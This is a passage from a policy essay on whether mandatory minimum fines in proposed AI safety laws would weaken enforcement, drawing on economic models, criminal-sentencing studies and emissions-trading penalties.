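A large increase in a fine still raises the expected penalty unless the government's chance of collecting it falls by at least the same factor. A tenfold increase, for example, fails to raise the expected penalty only if the government becomes at least ten times less likely to collect the fine.

Andreoni concluded that fines should rise with the severity of the offence. The simple version above leads to the same conclusion, because a more serious violation raises L, so jurors will accept a larger fine without needing more evidence.

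Experiments support the basic mechanism. *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence* (Feess, Schramm and Wohlschlegel) reports a laboratory game in which some participants decided whether to steal and others decided whether to punish, based on an unreliable signal of guilt. The punishers punished less often when fines were high and the signal was poor, and they worried far more about punishing the innocent than their own payoffs justified. In a further experiment, published under the same main title, Feess, Schildberg-Hörisch and colleagues (2015) let would-be violators and punishers respond to each other's choices. The results matched a theory in which reluctance to punish weakens the deterrent effect of a high fine. These games differ greatly from an attorney general suing an AI company, and a higher fine could still deter more violations overall despite this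 weakening.

Crime data give this argument some support, though they don't show harsher penalties encouraging crime, as Andreoni warned they could. An influential 1973 study by the economist Isaac Ehrlich found that penalties had large direct deterrent effects on crime rates. Andreoni's *Criminal Deterrence in the Reduced Form* (1995) instead estimated the total effect, which includes any fall in convictions, and found no marginal deterrent effect. Durlauf and Nagin, reviewing research on imprisonment and crime, tentatively concluded that mandatory minimum sentences are hard to justify as deterrents and that money spent on long sentences would do more good if spent on policing. Both findings concern people facing criminal punishment, and companies may weigh penalties more carefully.

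The state AI laws impose civil penalties, and in a civil case the government normally has to show only that a violation is more likely than not. Andreoni's result would apply most directly to S. 2938 if courts read its fine as criminal. In a civil case, it would apply only if judges and jurors quietly raised the standard of proof on their own. American judges generally don't tell jurors the penalty, but jurors could easily have heard about a minimum of $1 million a day.

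### Companies that hide, and companies with little left to lose

Companies can also lower their chance of punishment by spending money to avoid detection. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, added this possibility to the standard model and found that the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best, because avoidance is itself costly.

Suppose a developer can spend $3 million to hide a violation, which cuts its chance of paying a fine from 50% to 10%. If the fine is $5 million, hiding saves an expected $2 million and isn't worth it. If the fine is $10 million, hiding saves an expected $4 million, so the company hides. Its total expected cost is then $4 million ($3 million for concealment and $1 million in fines), compared with $2.5 million under the smaller fine.

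The higher fine did make the violation more expensive for the company, and in this model it can never make one cheaper, because every option, including hiding the violation, costs at least as much as before. Malik's argument therefore shows that high fines can be wasteful, but it gives no reason to expect more violations. However, the government now catches one violation in ten instead of one in two, which is a serious loss when the purpose of the law is to find out what dangerous systems have done, even if there are fewer violations.

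An AI developer would have plenty of ways to hide incidents. Since the state laws exempt deception by a model when a test provoked it, a company could be tempted to describe an embarrassing event as part of a test. It could also keep fewer logs, or discuss incidents only by phone.

A uniform penalty also fails to deter a company that has already broken the law from committing a worse violation. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, pointed out that if a thief loses a hand for taking five dollars, "he had just as well take $5,000". Stigler thought this loss of marginal deterrence was a better reason for limiting punishments than Becker's, which counted the offender's gain as a benefit to society.

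Suppose a statute fixed the penalty for any breach of an incident-reporting duty at $10 million. A developer loses control of a model, somebody is injured, and staff miss the 72-hour deadline by a day while they argue about whether the event qualifies. If they file the report now, its date proves the violation and the company owes $10 million. If they delete the logs instead and have a 20% chance of discovery, the company expects to pay $2 million, so the much graver offence costs less. Doubling the fixed penalty would double both amounts and widen the gap between them. To make late reporting cost less than concealment, the legislature would have to raise the penalty for concealment above $50 million or cut the penalty for lateness below $2 million.

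The Senate bill's minimum penalty grows with every day of a violation, so it depends on how long the violation lasted, not how bad it was. A developer that fails for a year to hand over one file because of a clerical mistake would owe at least $365 million, while one that releases an untested model and withdraws it after three days would owe at least $3 million.

Stigler did expect governments to pursue serious offenders more tenaciously, which would raise their chance of punishment and so restore some of the difference in expected punishment. That works less well when the offence is hiding something. Stigler also observed that convicting innocent people encourages crime because it reduces the reward for obeying the law. This could happen under a strict-liability minimum penalty tied to terms like "critical safety incident", at least until courts settle what those terms mean.

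### A regulator with one big weapon

Most regulatory enforcement never reaches trial, so the reactions of inspectors and agency lawyers may matter more than those of jurors. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) argued that regulators work best when they have a range of sanctions and can escalate one step at a time. Their example of an "enforcement pyramid" starts with persuasion, then moves up through a warning letter, civil fine, criminal prosecution and temporary shutdown to permanent loss of a licence. The regulator cooperates first, gets tougher if a company cheats, and relents when the company reforms, a strategy game theorists call tit-for-tat.

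Ayres and Braithwaite thought that a regulator is weaker when its only sanction is drastic, because companies know it will hardly ever use that sanction. An agency that can take a television station off the air, but can do nothing milder, cannot credibly threaten a station that commits a small breach. Ayres and Braithwaite illustrated the problem with five offences of increasing seriousness and a law with only two punishments, both suited to offences in the middle. The mildest offences go unpunished because either punishment would seem excessive, and the worst offence gets a punishment that everyone thinks is too light.

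A floor of $1 million a day has much the same defect, but Ayres and Braithwaite's account suggests that officials would not charge for a late report at all, instead of overcharging for it as under Becker's formula.

The book also gives reasons for starting gently that are unrelated to credibility. Prosecution is expensive, and a mines inspectorate that prosecutes first will spend more time in court than inspecting mines. Companies that expect punishment organise to resist it. Friendly inspectors learn more than those who act as law enforcers, because staff tip them off about problems. Finally, the book argues that regulators have to rely heavily on persuasion where technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up, which is a fair description of frontier AI.

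Punishment is still necessary. Chester Bowles drew on his time at the US agency that controlled prices during the Second World War to estimate that 20% of firms will obey any rule, 5% will try to evade it, and the other 75% will obey as long as the threat against the 5% is credible. If he is right, a regulator needs to be able to punish a few companies severely, and the rest need to see that it will.

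The evidence is suggestive, and much of it comes from Braithwaite's interviews and observation in nursing homes, coal mines and pharmaceutical companies. A study of 96 Australian agencies found a group that rarely or never used their enormous powers, such as taking over banks or halting production on oil rigs. The study notes that its data could not show whether these agencies achieved more than the others. Braithwaite's *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* stresses that a regulator can rely on persuasion only if it has lesser sanctions as well as a big one. Braithwaite's website lists later studies as evidence that the approach works, but he helped invent it.

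The enforcement pyramid suits frontier AI in one respect. Tit-for-tat needs a regulator and a company that deal with each other repeatedly, and the few large developers will deal with the same few regulators for years. But escalating one step at a time assumes the regulator will get another chance after the company first cheats. If the first serious breach leads to a catastrophe, a warning letter would come too late to do much good.

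Ayres and Braithwaite did find a place for punishment that officials cannot withhold, at the top of a second pyramid that applies to a whole industry. The pyramid starts with self-regulation. The next step is "enforced self-regulation", in which companies write their own rules and the government enforces them. California, New York and Illinois now do something close to this with safety frameworks. The third step is ordinary government rules with discretionary punishment, and the top step is the same kind of rules with mandatory punishment. Ayres and Braithwaite compared the top step to an army burning the bridges behind it, and Schelling used his house buyer to make the same point about commitment. On this view, a government should start with gentler methods and threaten an industry with fixed penalties if those fail.

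### Strict laws and idle agencies

Officials who dislike a harsh law can also hold back from the start, by issuing rules late or not at all. *Does Overregulation Cause Underregulation?* (Mendeloff, 1981) made this argument about toxic chemicals. The Clean Air Act told the Environmental Protection Agency to protect public health from hazardous air pollutants with "an ample margin of safety", whatever the cost. For a chemical that causes cancer, that could mean allowing no exposure at all. The agency did not want to defy the statute or close the industries that used vinyl chloride, so it put off setting a standard for almost three years after scientists found that the chemical caused cancer in humans. In about a decade, it regulated only four pollutants under this part of the Act.

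The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, had a similar record. Until the Reagan administration, it typically sought the strictest standard that would survive in court. Strict standards needed more evidence, took longer and attracted lawsuits. According to Mendeloff, the only major OSHA rule that industry didn't challenge was a 1977 standard for the chemical acrylonitrile, which was less strict than was technically possible. He thought halving exposure to five substances would probably save more lives for the money than cutting exposure to one by 95%.

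The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a similar argument in 1990. Ayres and Braithwaite cite both men for the paradox that extremely strict laws can cause underregulation.

Mendeloff acknowledged that the evidence that strictness had cost the public large health benefits was "a much weaker empirical case" than the theory. He also listed other causes of delay, including inexperience, too few good staff and scientific uncertainty. Bingham's longer list, in an article on workplace regulation, included political pressure to deregulate, lack of urgency among the media and interest groups, organised resistance by industry, and litigation. *Reorienting OSHA* (1989) counted about 300 chemicals for which OSHA had no exposure limit or a weaker one than industrial hygienists recommended. That backlog remained after eight years of an administration that wanted lighter regulation, so strict standards can't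 be the whole explanation.

These cases concern strict standards, which are different from harsh penalties. But an official who can't reduce a penalty may be able to narrow the rule that triggers it. Under S. 2938, a developer that failed to comply with a demand for training data or model weights would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. A cautious Secretary of Energy might make fewer demands or allow very long deadlines. An attorney general bound by a similar minimum penalty might decide that few deceptions by a model show the "materially" higher risk that makes them reportable. Neither response would appear in enforcement statistics, because there would be no violation on paper.

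### What supporters can say in reply

Most of these arguments depend on how much a harsher penalty deters officials from enforcing the rule, and the drop in enforcement needed can be very large. Suppose a court with full discretion would fine a developer $50,000 for filing a report two days late, but a mandatory minimum raises the fine to $2 million. The expected penalty would fall only if officials became less than one-fortieth as likely to bring the case. That seems far-fetched for an ordinary increase in severity.

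Non-enforcement is more plausible when the penalty looks absurd. An attorney general who thinks $2 million is a ridiculous penalty for two days' delay may bring no such cases, and then the expected penalty is zero however high the floor. Avoidance will probably be greatest for minor breaches and least for the worst ones, for which $365 million might look lenient. A high floor could therefore strengthen deterrence of grave violations while leaving small ones unpunished. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much the small ones matter, and they may matter quite a lot in a reporting system, where late or incomplete reports can be early signs of trouble.

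Ayres and Braithwaite accept that discretion also reduces the chance of punishment. They discuss a model by the political scientists Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin, in which a company that can negotiate over a penalty often does better by delaying compliance, because negotiation postpones the cost and may win concessions. Ayres and Braithwaite propose penalties that escalate while the company delays. They also concede that close cooperation between a regulator and an industry increases the risk of capture and corruption, and propose giving citizens' groups a formal role in enforcement to counter it.

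Stigler suspected that officials often lack good incentives to enforce a law well, and wrote that agencies tend to justify their budgets by listing what they have done. For example, the Federal Trade Commission could report that in 1966 it had inspected 12,625 plants and settled 213 cases about the labelling of furs and textiles, without knowing whether that was too many or too few. This is a reason to doubt the theory that officials will avoid imposing harsh penalties. An agency that wants impressive totals might welcome a fixed penalty of $1 million a day, and might use it mainly against late filings, which are easy to prove.

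The reply that most narrows these objections is that Andreoni, Malik and Stigler were writing about how severe a penalty is, not whether an official can reduce it. New York's penalty of $1,000 a day for having no disclosure statement is fixed, but it is unlikely to make a jury hesitate or lead a company to spend millions on evasion. A discretionary penalty capped at $5 billion could do both. Their models are a good argument against one large amount for every violation, but a much weaker one against a schedule of modest or carefully graded amounts that officials must apply.

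A harsh penalty is more likely to weaken enforcement when no one can reduce it. If a judge can lower the fine, a prosecutor can bring a doubtful case and a jury can find a violation, trusting the judge to be sensible. Without that power, a prosecutor who thinks the fine is too harsh can avoid it only by not bringing the case, and a jury only by finding no violation. The company then pays nothing, when it might otherwise have paid a smaller fine.

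### Three questions of fact

The two sides could agree on all the arithmetic and still disagree about the policy, because they predict different behavior.

1. **Do officials apply fixed penalties?** Supporters expect prosecutors, regulators, judges and juries to go on enforcing the law at something like the old rate. Opponents expect charge avoidance and nullification. What counts is whether the chance of punishment falls by a larger factor than the fine has risen.
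2. **Do companies still report incidents?** Supporters expect a heavy penalty for silence to make reporting the safer choice. Opponents expect companies to spend more on concealment, especially where a late report costs as much as a hidden one.
3. **Do the fines survive in court, and does the government collect them?** Supporters need companies to believe that they will eventually have to pay. Opponents expect judges to strike down penalties that look disproportionate, or governments to settle for much less before a judge has the chance.

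## Do juries, judges and prosecutors apply mandatory sentences?

Most of the evidence on whether officials apply fixed penalties comes from criminal courts, because legislatures have far more experience with fixed prison sentences than with fixed fines on companies. A mandatory sentence can make a punishment harsher, and it can also take away officials' power to reduce it. Most of the laws researchers have studied did both at once, and few studies can separate the two effects.

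### Juries when the penalty was death

In the early 1800s, English law punished more than 200 offences with death, including pickpocketing. Parliament abolished the death penalty for one kind of offence at a time: fraud in 1813, shoplifting in 1820, housebreaking in 1833, robbery in 1837, and rape in 1841. In most cases, judges sentenced offenders to transportation to Australia instead. *How Punishment Severity Affects Jury Verdicts* (Bindler and Hjalmarsson, 2018) used these dates as a natural experiment, drawing on about 105,000 cases tried between 1803 and 1871 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. For each offence, it compared the change in convictions when the offence stopped being capital with the change for offences whose status stayed the same. This removes the effect of anything that changed all trials alike.

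Juries became 7.6 percentage points (about 11%) more likely to convict on some charge, and 15.9 points more likely to convict on the original charge.

In *Episode 31* (2020) of the podcast Probable Causation, Hjalmarsson said the reaction differed between crimes. For violent and sexual offences, convictions rose by 37%. For property offences, the overall conviction rate hardly moved, but convictions on the original charge rose by 21%. The law often graded theft by the value of the goods, so a jury that wanted to spare a thief could find that the goods were worth less than five shillings. Most violent crimes had no lesser version, so juries could spare the defendant only by acquitting.

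The 7.6-point figure is the less certain of the two main results. There are only 25 offence categories, and under one stricter statistical test in Bindler and Hjalmarsson's online appendix, the result could be due to chance (p = 0.11). The result for the original charge passes every test they tried. They also searched the trial transcripts for words such as "witness" and "police" to check whether the evidence had improved when the penalties fell, and found no sign that it had.

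The American Revolution provided a second natural experiment by halting transportation to the colonies in 1776. Judges turned to prison, a milder sentence, for non-capital crimes. Juries had been 8% less likely to convict on these charges when transportation was available. When transportation resumed, to Australia, convictions fell again, but the drop was not statistically significant. This is a weaker design because the change affected nearly every offence, leaving no good comparison group.

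Both experiments measure the effect of severity and provide little evidence about rigidity. If anything, they are evidence against the idea that juries will convict as long as someone else can reduce the sentence later. Old Bailey juries could recommend mercy for a defendant they convicted, and did so less often after abolition. But before abolition, many still chose to acquit or to convict of a lesser offence.

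Jurors were reluctant to convict in capital cases, but this probably didn't make the death penalty a weaker threat than transportation. If abolition raised convictions for violent and sexual crimes by 37%, juries had previously convicted about 73% as often as they would have under the milder sentence. The expected punishment was lower under the old law only if a death sentence was less than 1.37 times as bad as transportation. Becker noted that courts seldom carried out the death penalty for lesser crimes, so the difference in severity was smaller than the statutes suggest, but a death sentence was probably still more than 1.37 times as bad.

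### Detroit judges and the two-year rule

Michigan's felony firearm law, which took effect on 1 January 1977, added two years in prison, on top of any other sentence, for anyone who had a gun while committing a felony. Detroit should have been a good place for it to work, because the county prosecutor had campaigned for the law, advertised it on billboards ("One With a Gun Gets You Two"), told staff to charge it whenever the facts allowed, and forbidden them to drop the charge in plea deals.

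That left the judges with most of the remaining discretion. Loftin, Heumann and McDowall (1983), in *Mandatory Sentencing and Firearms Violence*, collected every case that Detroit's felony court finished from 1976 to 1978 and that was originally charged as one of eleven violent felonies. For six of these offences, they compared gun cases with other cases before and after the law. They also interviewed judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers.

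For four of the six offences, the law made no significant difference to the average sentence across everyone charged. The interviews suggest this was because people who worked in the court shared a sense of the usual sentence for a typical crime, which they called the "going rate". One judge said that an armed robber who would have received five years before the law now received "two plus three". The judge could not reduce the two years for the gun, but could shorten the sentence for the robbery to keep the total at five.

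Cutting the robbery sentence to offset the mandatory two years worked only when that sentence was long enough. Defence lawyers could once get a first-time robber with a job a sentence of a year and a day, but judges now had to add two years to that. So some sentences rose. Among defendants who went to prison, time served rose significantly for four of the six offences, by between 266 and 662 days.

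Felonious assault, the least serious of the six, was harder to handle because the usual sentence often involved no prison time. Defence lawyers asked for a trial before a judge instead of a jury, sometimes after agreeing the result in private. Courthouse staff called these "wired" trials. The judge might decide that the prosecution had not proved the gun worked, or might convict the defendant of a misdemeanour, which removed the gun charge. One judge admitted sometimes finding that there was no gun because that result seemed just, and gave the example of a father of four who hit his wife during a family crisis. Prosecutors objected on the record, but a defence lawyer said that most of them knowingly went along with it.

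This is nullification by judges. It reduced convictions substantially but did not cancel the law. The table uses Loftin and colleagues' estimates to work out what happened to people charged with felonious assault with a gun, and what would have happened if gun cases had followed the same trend as other assaults.

| Felonious assault with a gun, 1977–78 | If gun cases had followed the trend | With the gun law |
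|---|---|---|
| Convicted of any charge | 58% | 44% |
| Jailed, if convicted | 20% | 44% |
| Average time, if jailed | 315 days | 581 days |
| Chance of jail for each person charged | 12% | 19% |
| Expected time for each person charged | 36 days | 112 days |

The law reduced convictions by about a quarter but tripled the expected punishment. By the test in the previous section, this result clearly favours severity, even in the offence where courts resisted most. The statute was meant to guarantee two years for anyone with a gun, yet more than half of those convicted served no time. Whether a defendant served the two years depended a good deal on the lawyer and the judge, although the law's supporters had promised equal treatment.

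Michigan's law made sentences both more severe and more rigid. Judges' shortening of the rest of the sentence to offset the mandatory term is mainly evidence about rigidity, since many of them were willing to send robbers to prison for years but wanted to choose the total themselves.

Loftin and colleagues found no effect on crime that they could attribute to the law. Gun homicides fell by almost eleven a month, but violent crime had begun to fall five months before the law took effect, and gun assaults did not change. They thought it more likely that armed offenders did not care about an extra two years than that lenient judges had weakened the deterrent, because publicity had convinced many defendants that the threat was serious. They also mention a study of a Massachusetts law that set a mandatory one-year sentence for illegally carrying a gun. That study gave some indication that a broader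 law could reduce some violent crime.

Michigan's courts have since applied the law on a large scale. In 2018, 10,000 people in the state's prisons had at least one sentence under it, according to Safe & Just Michigan's *The Problems of Mandatory Sentencing* (2020). Most people convicted under it were Black men. The group, which campaigns for reform, also says in *MI Felony Firearm Law Drives Prison Population and Racial Disparities* (2020) that prosecutors across the state use the law unevenly.

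### New York's drug law and the cost of forbidding deals

In 1973, New York introduced very long mandatory sentences for selling heroin. Even a street dealer caught selling less than an eighth of an ounce faced at least a year in prison and possibly life, with lifetime parole after release. The law also made penalties more rigid by limiting plea bargaining. A defendant indicted for a class A-III offence, the lowest of the three top-level drug offences, could not plead guilty to anything less.

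People often cite New York as proof that officials evade harsh laws. The most thorough evaluation, the Joint Committee on New York Drug Law Evaluation's *The Nation's Toughest Drug Law* (1978), supports a more limited conclusion. It followed felony drug arrests through the courts:

| Stage | 1972–73 | First half of 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests that led to an indictment | 39% | 25% |
| Indictments that led to a conviction | 86% | 80% |
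| Convictions that led to prison or jail | 33% | 55% |
| Arrests that led to prison or jail | 11% | 11% |

The chance of prison after conviction rose by two-thirds, but the chance of prison after arrest did not change. Had indictments and convictions held steady, an arrested person's risk of prison would have risen from 11% to 18%. The committee rejected the explanation that prosecutors had dropped cases to avoid the law, because indictments had fallen by a similar amount for other felonies and prosecutors generally did not respond to the plea rules by making deals before indictment. It could not explain the small fall in convictions.

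Judges mostly applied the sentences. More than 80% of people convicted of class A drug felonies went to prison, and the others were informants or aged 16 to 18, for whom the law allowed exceptions. Prison terms also got longer. Under the old law, 3% of people imprisoned for drug felonies had a minimum term of more than three years, compared with 22% in 1974 and 1975. So the expected punishment after an arrest rose, even though the chance of prison did not change.

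The trouble came from delay, because a defendant who could not plead to a lesser charge had little to lose by going to trial. In New York City, the share of drug indictments that went to trial rose from 6% to 16%. The share for other felonies also rose, to 12%, so the drug law can't account for all of the increase. A trial could take ten to fifteen times as long as a case without one. By mid-1976, half of the drug cases the city's courts were finishing were over a year old, and 2,600 more were waiting, although the state had created 31 new courts in the city to handle the load. Some judges said that colleagues who disliked imprisoning promising candidates for rehabilitation had granted postponements more readily than usual.

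Erie County, which includes Buffalo, avoided this. Its prosecutors offered class A-III defendants prison sentences with short minimum terms in return for guilty pleas. The demand for trials did not rise, and by 1976 the county was sending five times as many drug offenders to prison or jail as in 1973. The state moved in the same direction in July 1976, when the legislature lifted the strictest limits on class A-III plea bargains but kept the severe sentences for the most serious offences.

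None of this produced a lasting fall in heroin use or related crime, even in Erie County. Dealers became more cautious for a while in late 1973, after a large publicity campaign. The committee thought deterrence might have been stronger if the real threat had matched the advertised one, but could not say how much enforcement that would have taken.

Police officials and prosecutors had expected the harsh sentences to make informants harder to recruit, but law enforcement officials later agreed that they had more informants at every level of the drug trade. The law allowed a judge to give certain informants lifetime probation instead of prison, so helping the police was one of the few ways to avoid it. Department of Justice Canada's *Mandatory Minimum Penalties* describes Baylson's similar argument that exemptions for offenders who give substantial help allow prosecutors to reach accomplices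 who would otherwise go undetected.

The 1973 law also required prison for anyone convicted of a second felony of any kind. In small samples from New York City, the share of convicted repeat offenders sent to state prison rose from 58% to 76%. But the share of arrested repeat offenders sent there fell from 20% to 13%, because fewer arrests led to indictments and fewer indictments led to convictions. Six of the 25 people convicted under the new rule avoided prison. In five of those cases the earlier conviction seems to have been missing from the file, which would explain the outcome without anyone having objected to the law.

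### Prosecutors who charge something else

Rigid sentencing rules bind a judge only after a prosecutor has chosen the charge. The clearest measurement of how prosecutors use that choice comes from the "three strikes" laws of the 1990s, which imposed very long sentences on people with earlier serious convictions. *Making the Crime Fit the Penalty* (Bjerk, 2005) found that, for people arrested for a felony in several states, prosecutors became significantly more likely to reduce the charge to a misdemeanour when a felony conviction would have triggered a three-strikes sentence. Hjalmarsson puts it at almost twice as likely.

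Bjerk calculated that a researcher who ignored these charge reductions would overstate the laws' effect on average sentences by almost 30%. For example, if the laws appeared to add 13 months to the average sentence, they would have added about 10. The laws made sentences both more severe and more rigid, so Bjerk's result can't show whether prosecutors were avoiding the severity or the rigidity.

California's three-strikes law, passed in 1994, was the broadest. A second strike doubled the usual sentence, and a third brought life in prison with no parole for about 25 years. *Symbol and Substance*, a study of the law's effect on felony sentencing, notes that the list of strikes included non-violent crimes such as burglary, and that prosecutors could treat any felony as the third. This moved discretion to prosecutors, who for some minor crimes could choose between a misdemeanour charge that could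 bring a short jail term and a felony charge that could bring life.

The political scientist Elsa Chen found that elected prosecutors and judges in California used their discretion widely under the state's three-strikes law. This discretion was a "safety valve" that kept some proportion between crimes and sentences, but it also let local politics influence sentencing. Eligible offenders were more likely to receive three-strikes sentences in counties with larger Latino populations, and counties with higher unemployment applied the law more strictly. Naomi Harlin Goodno, who thinks the law worked, counts the discretion of judges and prosecutors among its built-in safeguards. In 2022, according to Penn State's *Mandatory Minimums and Sentencing Enhancements*, California's Supreme Court was still considering whether prosecutors had to ask for the longer sentences. Pennsylvania's prosecutors could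 also choose which eligible offenders would receive the mandatory minimum, and *Prosecutorial Discretion and the Imposition of Mandatory Minimum Sentences* (Ulmer, Kurlychek and Kramer, 2007) examines how they decided.

States that passed three-strikes laws did not always use them. *I'd Rather Be Hanged for a Sheep Than a Lamb* (Iyengar 2008) reports that about two dozen states and the federal government had such laws by 1997. By 2000, California had sentenced more than 40,000 people under its law, and no other state had reached 1,000. Iyengar writes that many states ignored their statutes, and attributes California's stricter enforcement to the law's breadth and to judges' lack of discretion. That explanation is hard to reconcile with Chen's findings. Some of the gap between California and other states must come from narrower laws that covered fewer people, so the gap overstates how much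 officials elsewhere avoided using theirs.

### Whether the harsher laws deterred crime anyway

The best evidence for mandatory sentences also comes from California. In *Does Three Strikes Deter?*, Helland and Tabarrok (2007) compared people convicted of an offence that counted as a strike with people tried for such an offence but convicted of one that did not count. The two groups should be similar apart from the luck of the trial, but the first was closer to a life sentence. People with two strikes had 17–20% fewer felony arrests afterwards. Because the comparison covers what people did after sentencing, it separates the fear of the next sentence from the effect of locking people up. As a check, Helland and Tabarrok repeated the comparison in states without such laws.

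Given what happened in Detroit, trial outcomes may not be purely random. If judges and juries gave lesser verdicts to defendants who seemed less dangerous, the people without the extra strike would have reoffended less anyway. The measured deterrent effect would then be too small, so sympathetic verdicts probably don't explain the finding.

Iyengar found even larger effects. A person's record counted towards a longer sentence only after a "triggering" offence, so two people who committed the same crimes in a different order could face very different punishments. By comparing such people, Iyengar estimated that the law cut offending by 20% among people facing a second strike and 28% among those facing a third.

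Earlier studies disagreed about the law's effect on crime. One found negligible differences in crime between counties that enforced the law strictly and counties that didn't. Another compared states and found little effect on crime overall but more murders. A third found significant declines in the offences that triggered the law. Iyengar argues that these studies lacked a good comparison group and that using the order of offences solves this problem.

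But the law also gave a burglar and a robber with a gun the same sentence for a third strike, the loss of marginal deterrence that Stigler warned about. Iyengar found that among people facing a third strike, the chance that a new crime would be violent rose by 8 or 9 percentage points. Some offenders also moved to commit crimes in neighbouring states.

Whether that makes the law a failure depends on how violent these offenders were before. Suppose people facing a third strike would have committed 100 crimes, 20 of them violent. If the law cuts the total by 28% and raises the violent share by 9 points to 29%, 72 crimes remain, about 21 of them violent. There are 29 fewer non-violent crimes, and the number of violent crimes has hardly changed. If 40 of the 100 would have been violent, the same changes reduce violent crimes to about 35. If only 10 would have been, violent crimes rise to about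 14.

Both studies again mix the effects of severity and rigidity. But the shift towards violence comes from one kind of rigidity, a single punishment for crimes of very different gravity. A law could avoid this shift by fixing a higher sentence for the worse crime, without giving officials any more discretion.

### What changes when the defendant is an AI company

Officials in these cases resisted harsh fixed sentences, but usually only in part. Convictions for gun assault in Detroit fell by about a quarter, and prosecutors in Bjerk's study removed about a quarter of the apparent rise in sentences. Neither effect is close to the collapse that the case against fixed penalties depends on. The increases in severity were also mostly large. But a company accused of hiding an AI incident differs from a robber in ways that could make resistance either stronger or weaker.

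Sympathy should have less influence on civil fines for AI companies than it had on Old Bailey juries, which were saving people from the gallows. Those juries protected women more than men. When Parliament abolished the death penalty for violent crimes, the chance of conviction rose by 30 percentage points for women and 18 for men. No one loses their life or liberty when a company pays a civil fine, and a corporation with billions in revenue is a very unsympathetic defendant. Jurors might still worry about its employees, or about a small developer that a year of fines could bankrupt.

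Detroit's judges acted partly out of kindness, but they also thought that each crime had a proper sentence, and they would presumably think the same about a two-day delay in filing a report. They had a usual sentence for robbery because they had sentenced thousands of robbers. No court has yet set a penalty for breaching a frontier AI law, so judges would have no habit to defend. A legislature that set a minimum now would be establishing the usual penalty, which is easier than changing one.

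Courts could still reduce a fixed fine. S. 2938 sets a minimum of $1 million for each day of violation, so a judge could lower the total by counting fewer days, much as juries valued stolen goods below five shillings to spare thieves the death penalty. A judge who thought $30 million too much for a data file missing for 30 days could find that the developer's duty to hand it over began on the twenty-ninth day, and impose $2 million. The judge could not go below $1 million without finding no violation.

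An attorney general would have the same choice as the prosecutors Bjerk studied. Instead of alleging that a developer concealed a critical safety incident, the government could allege a violation of a general consumer-protection law with flexible penalties, or accept a corrected report and bring no case. The company's lawyers would ask for one of these outcomes early and repeatedly. Unlike most people facing a third strike, a large developer can pay for expert advice before the government decides what to allege.

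A handful of AI cases can't clog a court system, so New York's backlog would not recur in the same form, but the incentive behind it could. If a statute forbade the government to settle for less than the minimum, a developer facing $365 million would gain nothing by admitting the violation, and one long lawsuit could occupy a small team of state lawyers for years. S. 2938 has no such ban, so its enforcers could do what Erie County's prosecutors did and offer a lower penalty in exchange for a quick admission. That would resolve cases faster but give up some of the certainty that a fixed minimum is supposed to provide.

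Companies may also respond to the threat more than offenders do. A developer's lawyers would know the penalty exactly, but they would have no past cases to show that anyone would impose it. A person with two strikes in California, by contrast, had been personally warned by a court and could see thousands of others serving long sentences. New York dealers became cautious in 1973, then relaxed once they learned how the law was enforced in practice. AI companies would learn how their own penalty was enforced from the first few cases.

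The number of enforcers probably matters most. The studies average the choices of many prosecutors and judges, some eager and some reluctant, which is partly why avoidance removed only part of each law's effect. California has one attorney general to enforce its AI law, as do New York and Illinois. If that person won't apply the minimum, no stricter prosecutor in another county can bring the case.

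## Do regulators apply fixed penalties to companies?

The closest precedents for an AI penalty come from pollution and tax law, which have imposed fixed or minimum fines on companies since the 1990s. Two emissions markets charge a set sum for every excess ton. New Jersey and California set minimum fines for water pollution. A federal penalty for undisclosed tax shelters caused so much trouble that Congress rewrote it within six years.

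### A charge for every excess ton

The US Acid Rain Program began in 1995 and covers power plants that burn fossil fuels. It caps their sulfur dioxide emissions at 8.95 million tons a year, about half of what power plants emitted in 1980, according to the Environmental Protection Agency's *Progress Report* (2022). Companies hold and trade allowances, each good for one ton. Instruments in the smokestacks measure the gas continuously, and after each year ends the agency compares each plant's emissions with the allowances in its account.

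A power plant that emits more tons than its allowances cover owes a fixed penalty for each excess ton. Congress set the penalty in 1990 at $2,000 a ton, adjusted for inflation, and PolicyRisk's *EPA Hikes Fines for Polluting Power Plants* (2025) gives the 2025 figure as about $5,053. A plant that emitted 10,100 tons with 10,000 allowances would owe about $505,300. Federal rules, reproduced in J. J. Keller's *§72.9 Standard requirements*, require owners to "pay without demand", so the company owes the money even if no official has asked for it. It must also submit a plan to offset the excess tons. The EPA keeps its other enforcement powers, so it can still pursue a plant that cheats on purpose.

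Plants in the programme emitted 936,000 tons in 2021, 94% less than in 1990, according to EPA's *2021 Power Sector Programs* (2023). The penalty can explain only a little of this drop. The same report cites other trends in the power industry, and emissions are now about a tenth of the cap, so a company that runs short can easily buy allowances. The programme is better evidence that an automatic charge can stay in place for decades without anyone trying to avoid it.

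That certainty comes from measurement, which is expensive. PolicyRisk's *EPA Renews Acid-Rain Paperwork, Keeping the Forms Coming* (2025) reports that monitoring, permits and paperwork cost 1,195 respondents about $286 million a year, or roughly $240,000 each. In Becker's model, a regulator can save money by catching fewer offenders and fining them more. The Acid Rain Program instead combines near-certain detection with a moderate fine.

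### Europe's €100 a tonne

The EU's carbon market works similarly. Each year, the operator of a factory or power station must hand over enough allowances to cover its emissions for the previous year. An operator that fails to do so owes €100 for each tonne of carbon dioxide not covered, and still has to hand over the missing allowances the following year. National authorities also publish its name. During a trial period from 2005 to 2007, the penalty was €40 per tonne.

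Two Swedish paper companies in the Billerud group tested how rigid the penalty was. On 30 April 2007 they had enough allowances in their accounts to cover their emissions but had not surrendered them, which they blamed on an internal administrative breakdown. Sweden's environmental protection agency fined one company €433,120 for 10,828 tonnes and the other €1,697,320 for 42,433 tonnes.

The companies appealed, and Sweden's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether a national court could excuse or reduce the penalty. In *Billerud Karlsborg AB and Billerud Skärblacka AB v Naturvårdsverket* (2013), the Court held that only *force majeure* could excuse an operator, meaning unusual and unforeseeable events beyond its control that made compliance impossible despite all due care. It also held that a national court could not reduce the penalty for being disproportionate.

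The Court's reasons for upholding a penalty without discretion are a useful checklist:

- The market depends on exact accounts of who holds which allowances, so a late surrender does damage even if nobody pollutes more.
- A fixed sum stops traders from gambling on deadlines and prices, and makes 28 national authorities treat the same breach alike.
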